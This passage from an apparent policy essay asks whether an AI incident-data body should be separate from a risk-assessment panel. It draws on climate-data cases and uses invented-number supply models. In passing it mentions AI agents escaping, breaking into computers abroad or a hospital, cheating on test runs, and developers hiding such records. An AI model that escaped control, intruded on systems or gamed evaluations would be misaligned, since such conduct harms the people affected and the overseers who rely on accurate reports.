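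But the panel would then both choose the measure and judge the risk by it. The governments that fought over income groups in Berlin could also have fought over the formula. Continuity would suffer too, because each new set of panel members could drop or change an awkward indicator just when its trend became interesting.

No matter which institution is responsible for the official indicator, other groups should be able to calculate their own, as they do for global temperature. Outside researchers were able to test NOAA's revision of its sea temperature record within 19 months because they had access to other measurements of the same temperatures.

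The boundary should still come after the indicator, so that there is at least one official series that the panel can't change. The data body would calculate the indicator by a method fixed in advance, and publish alternative results whenever another defensible rule changed the figure by more than, say, a factor of two. The panel could calculate other indicators under its own name. The data body would never have to say how dangerous a model is, but it would still have to decide whether a particular run involved cheating, and the company that built the model would have good reason to dispute that decision.

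## Whether data keep coming when the findings are unwelcome

A data body can compute indicators only while others supply it with records. Supporters of separation expect governments and companies to keep supplying them even after the assessment panel reaches findings they dislike. Sceptics doubt this because suppliers know the panel will use their records. Each side could be right about some suppliers, and a small model helps show which ones.

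### A supplier's choice

The model is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any of the proposals for AI. In it, a state weighs four quantities when deciding whether to take part in international monitoring.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B | The benefit of other members' data, which the state would lose if it withheld its own | Varies |
| c | The cost of supplying its own data | 1 |
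| A | The value of a say in the assessment | 1 |
| L | The cost of unwelcome findings that leaving would remove | 7 |

L is smaller than the total harm from a finding, because the panel will publish its report whether or not the state is a member. Leaving only spares the state things like paying for the report and formally approving conclusions that contradict its own policy.

A combined body offers membership as a package, so the state stays if

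B − c + A − L > 0

With two bodies, the state makes two separate decisions. It supplies data if B − c > 0, and it sits on the panel if A − L > 0. Here A − L is −6, so the state always leaves the panel, but whether it keeps supplying data depends on B.

| B | In a combined body | With two bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 1 + 1 − 7 = −2, so it leaves and takes its data with it | 5 − 1 = 4, so it supplies data but leaves the panel |
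| 9 | 9 − 1 + 1 − 7 = 2, so it stays for both | 9 − 1 = 8, so it supplies data but leaves the panel |
| 0.5 | 0.5 − 1 + 1 − 7 = −6.5, so it leaves | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it supplies nothing and leaves the panel |

At B = 5, data keep coming only if collection is separated from assessment. At B = 9, data keep coming under either arrangement, but with separation the panel loses a member that a combined body would have kept. At B = 0.5, no data come under either arrangement.

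In general, separation prevents the loss of data when B lies between c and c + L − A, or between 1 and 7 in this example. That range widens as the findings become more unwelcome. Separation is therefore most useful for risks that embarrass powerful states, provided those states need one another's data.

The US exit from the IPCC is consistent with both B = 5 and B = 9, because a state with either value would leave the panel and keep exchanging weather readings. The two cases differ only in what the United States would have done if a single body had handled both the assessments and the weather data, which nobody can observe.

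In all three cases the state minds the findings more than it values its say. If it instead values its say more, with A = 3, L = 1 and B = 0.5, a combined body gets the data, because 0.5 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 1.5. A separate data body gets no data, because the state was in effect trading its records for a say. Developing countries did fight for more influence over the UN AI Panel, though few of them hold much data on advanced AI to offer in exchange.

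### Which case fits AI

Weather readings are valuable to nearly every state that supplies them. With AI data, contributions and benefits are much less even. Much of any shared pool would describe American companies, which the US government can question directly. The US and China would each like to know more about the other's models, but each would also be telling a rival about its own strengths, so c is high for both. Most other states would gain a lot from the pool and have little to put into it. The states that matter most are therefore probably close to B = 0.5 for data on computing power and tests of unreleased models.

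Publishing everything openly makes this worse. A government that can download the data body's figures without contributing loses nothing by withholding its own, so its B is close to zero. The WMO's core data are also free to all, but a country that withholds weather readings makes its own forecasts worse. An AI data body could reserve some material, such as details of attack methods, for governments that contribute. This would give governments a reason to supply data, but it would somewhat weaken the equal access proposed earlier.

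Warnings about attacks under way are more promising. An agent that escapes in one country can break into computers in another, so each government can benefit from the others' reports. National computer-emergency teams have exchanged warnings about security flaws for decades. B = 5 is plausible for these warnings, and separating collection from assessment could help.

The model also assumes that data do no harm until a panel interprets them, which is often false. Let s be the share of L that the data cause by themselves. A state then supplies a separate data body only if

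B − c − sL > 0

Nobody is blamed for a temperature reading from Nepal, so its s is close to zero. For a record that names the company whose agent broke into a hospital, s is close to one. When B = 5, separating collection from assessment no longer keeps the data coming once s exceeds 4/7, or about 57%.

### Money for climate observation

Climate observation has not escaped the cuts that hit the IPCC, which suggests that unwelcome findings are not the only thing that puts data at risk. The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS) identifies gaps in the measurement of the atmosphere, oceans and land, and works with others to close them, but it does not assess the dangers of climate change. At the UN climate summit in November 2025, its steering committee chair, Thelma Krug, said that the United States had paid for 2024 but not for 2025, and that GCOS could not continue beyond 2027 if this went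 on, according to The Irish Times' *Data on weather systems keeping Ireland unusually mild at risk* (2025).

Fischer (2025), in *GCOS Statement to COP30-SBSTA63*, gave governments the same deadline for the secretariat and appealed to them directly for money, which GCOS had never done. He also warned of shrinking networks on the ground and uncertain replacements for satellites. The US government stopped paying the IPCC and GCOS in the same year, although only the IPCC assesses climate risk. Being separate from risk assessment did not protect GCOS, perhaps because American forecasters can get their daily readings without GCOS. In the model's terms, a state can have a high B for the weather exchange and a low B for the office that looks after the long-term record.

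Other gaps in the data are unrelated to the findings. GCOS (2026) examined 40 of its stations in 17 Pacific countries and territories from April 2025 to March 2026. Of the 480 monthly reports due, 246 (51%) arrived. Pacific island countries are among the most eager for strong climate findings, so they have no political reason to hold back readings.

Cost is a better explanation for the missing weather data. The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a UN fund, pays for weather stations in poor countries. According to SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026), only 9% of the surface stations and 13% of the weather-balloon stations required by WMO rules in the least developed countries and small island states report to the agreed standard. In 39 fragile or war-torn states, SOFF counts only seven reporting surface stations. The obstacles it describes are practical.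 Builders in the Pacific have had to work around unexploded munitions from the Second World War, and a planned site in Mozambique was found to be in the shadow of a 15-metre building.

The missing readings would help other countries too. In experiments, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts found that more observations from regions with few stations could cut forecast errors by over 30% in Africa and by up to 20% in the Pacific islands. A poor state pays the whole cost of a station, but other countries get part of the benefit, so c can exceed B even when the station is worth building. SOFF in effect changes this calculation by paying the state. By April 2026 it had approved $126 million for 23 countries, and in Rwanda the number of stations that meet the standard has risen from one to four. SOFF says it needs another $150 million by 2027.

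An AI data body would need a similar fund. Without one, it would receive few incident reports from countries that cannot spare staff to investigate incidents, and readers might take the gap as a sign of safety.

### The missing morning balloons

Staff shortages can interrupt data collection even in a rich country that badly needs the data. The US National Weather Service, part of NOAA, lost about 15% of its staff to job cuts and buyouts in 2025, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*. Launching a weather balloon usually takes two people, and some offices no longer had two people available early in the morning.

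On 13 April 2026, tornadoes hit eastern Kansas, though forecasters had seen almost no chance of any that morning. HPPR's *Kansas and Missouri are surprised by tornadoes after weather service cuts* (2026) reports that no weather balloons had gone up on schedule across an area about 1,000 miles wide, centred on the Southwest. They went up early that afternoon, when storms were already forming. The weather service replied that almost all of its roughly 92 launch sites were working normally, with only a few missed launches, and that its forecasting models showed no sign of getting worse.

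Both accounts may be roughly true. An office that launches at 2 p.m. instead of 7 a.m. has not missed a launch, but forecasters lose the simultaneous picture of the atmosphere that WMO rules are meant to provide. One surprising tornado is not enough evidence to settle whether this harmed forecasts. Gerard (2026), a former NOAA meteorologist, says in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites* that large parts of the central and western United States went without morning readings for months. He finds the evidence on forecasting models mixed but thinks the gaps made forecasters' morning work harder and damaged their confidence.

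The gaps on the mainland closed on 1 November 2026, after the agency told its offices to return to the WMO timetable. CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches* confirms the order. Gerard believes the problems in Alaska continue.

Officials caused these gaps by cutting the payroll of an agency whose data the country needed, not in response to any finding. The model cannot explain this because in it, a government is a single actor that weighs all the benefits and harms. In practice, the officials who cut a budget seldom have to make a forecast with the missing data. Strong demand for the data may have helped bring the balloons back, since meteorologists noticed the gaps on a public map and complained. But the agency was also hiring hundreds of new staff by July, which would be a simpler explanation.

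In its budget plans, the administration distinguishes between daily forecasts and long-term research. It proposed a 40% cut for NOAA as a whole but a modest increase for the weather service, according to Mother Jones. Congress decides the actual budget, but if it followed the proposal, the data with the most daily users would be the safest, which fits the first part of the model well.

Ocean measurements have fewer daily users, and much of the network depends on one country. Speech, Abraham and colleagues (2026), in *Ocean Monitoring is in Trouble*, describe a study which found that the error in estimates of how fast the ocean is warming would rise by 163% if the United States withdrew its instruments. That is worse than losing 80% of all ocean data at random, because random losses would leave some readings everywhere, while American instruments cover areas that no other country does. The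 four scientists were arguing for more European and Asian funding, and at least one of them, Kevin Trenberth, also worked on the study. Near-global coverage of the upper 2,000 metres dates only from about 2005, according to the study's abstract, which Revkin reproduces in *Ocean Observations Underpinning Climate Forecasts Are at Risk*.

AI monitoring would depend on even fewer data suppliers. If a leading company stopped reporting what its agents did in internal tests, nobody could estimate the missing figures from its competitors' records.

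### Figures that need no panel

National greenhouse gas emissions figures can be unwelcome as soon as they appear. The climate convention requires countries to report them but does not fine those that fail to, so the duty did little to stop the United States from withholding its figures in 2025. Formal withdrawal would end that duty a year after written notice. The French negotiator Paul Watkinson, quoted by Carbon Brief, expects no further US reports whether or not the country withdraws.

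The IPCC can manage without some of these reports. William Lamb of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research told Carbon Brief that it often uses emissions data from third parties, though he still considers national inventories important. The United States can still read the reports that other countries publish, so it gave up very little by withholding its own. This puts the case close to B = 0.5.

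Employment figures are a harder test for separation because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes them, deals almost entirely in data. It counts jobs and does not judge whether the economy is in danger or who is to blame. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. Such revisions are routine because some employers answer the survey late. Within hours, President Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, who was in the second year of a four-year term, and claimed without evidence that she had rigged the figures.

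Everyone already knew what a weak jobs report meant, so leaving the interpretation to others gave her no protection. In the model, s was close to one. But the bureau kept publishing the figures. Five weeks later, its staff reported that the economy had lost 13,000 jobs in June, the first monthly loss since 2020. They had a published timetable, an established method and many users in business and finance who would have noticed a missing report. None of this required a separate assessment panel, but the bureau took decades to build that position, and an AI data body would start without it.

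The dismissal may still do damage that would not be visible in any data release. A successor who knows why McEntarfer lost her job might hesitate to publish a large revision, and readers who suspect such hesitation may trust an accurate figure less.

### Data that companies own

Companies make the same kind of calculation as states, except that their data can also be their product. WindBorne, an American company, flies balloons that can steer and stay up far longer than ordinary ones, and the National Weather Service wants to use WindBorne's readings alongside its own. If the first weather service to buy such readings could pass them on to every other service free, the company would have only one customer. Its cost of sharing data therefore includes the sales it would lose. The WMO allows licence conditions on recommended data, which leaves room to protect those sales.

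A company may still share data if it gains something else by doing so. In 2020 the pandemic grounded many of the airliners that normally report wind and temperature. The satellite company Spire gave weather centres free use of its measurements for several months, which helped forecasters and showed future customers what the data were worth. NOAA signed a purchase contract with Spire later that year. Governments that want a permanent supply have to pay for it, and pay more for the right to share it.

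A data body could pay for some AI data, for example by buying usage statistics or funding the computing time to rerun a test. Payment would work badly for records of failure, such as an account of how a developer's agents escaped. Companies withhold these records mainly because they are embarrassing, and no customer will pay enough to outweigh that.

A company can also decide separately whether to share each record, whereas a state joins or leaves an organisation as a whole. Suppose a developer has eight incidents in one quarter, five minor and three serious. Publishing any incident brings it a benefit of 2, because other developers share theirs in return. The bad publicity does it harm of 1 for each minor incident and 6 for each serious one, so it publishes the five minor incidents and withholds the rest. The data body then truthfully reports five incidents, none of them serious. The assessment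 panel would have noticed if the developer had refused to take part, but it cannot see that three incidents are missing, so it concludes that the safeguards are working.

Hugging Face had its own logs and reported its breach before OpenAI did, so OpenAI had far less choice about disclosure than a developer whose agent misbehaves only on the developer's own computers.

### Making companies hand data over

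The European Union has gone furthest in requiring companies to hand over data. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from companies that offer general-purpose AI models on the European market. The Commission has had the power to enforce these demands since 2 August 2026. It must state the purpose of each request, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A company that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

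Under the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission and, if it gives good reasons, can ask the Commission to request information from a company on its behalf. This is close to the right to request data in the rules sketched earlier, except that the company can't simply refuse. But the information goes to a regulator that could use it to penalise the company, and much of it stays confidential as a trade secret, so rival assessors outside the EU institutions would see little of it.

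A California law that took effect in January 2026 imposes a narrower duty. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The state is due to publish anonymous summaries once a year, starting in 2027. These summaries would help a data body count incidents, but might not let it match a California report with a European one about the same event.

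The model shows how large a penalty has to be. Let L now stand for the full harm to a company when an incident becomes known, F for the fine for hiding it, and q for the chance that somebody finds out. A company that hides an incident suffers both the bad publicity and the fine if it is caught. It does better to report if

c − B + L < q × (L + F)

If c = 1, B = 0.5 and L = 7, reporting costs the company 7.5. The fine for not reporting must then exceed 23 if the chance of being caught is one in four, but only 3 if it is three in four.

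For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the highest European fine would be €600 million. If the company had a one in four chance of paying that, the expected fine would be €150 million, and regulators seldom impose the maximum. A company about to sell shares to the public might lose more than €150 million if news of a serious breach came out.

Aviation encourages reporting by reducing the risk to people who report. Pilots and others who report a mistake to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. NASA also removes names before it shares the reports. Anonymity can protect pilots because there are many of them, but it would give AI companies less protection, because only a handful build the most advanced models and readers could often guess which one had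 written a report.

Both approaches work better when outsiders are likely to discover what a company leaves out. Victims, former employees and independent testers all make this more likely, but they are least likely to help with models that a company has not released. European law is also weakest for these models, because its duties mainly concern models on the market.
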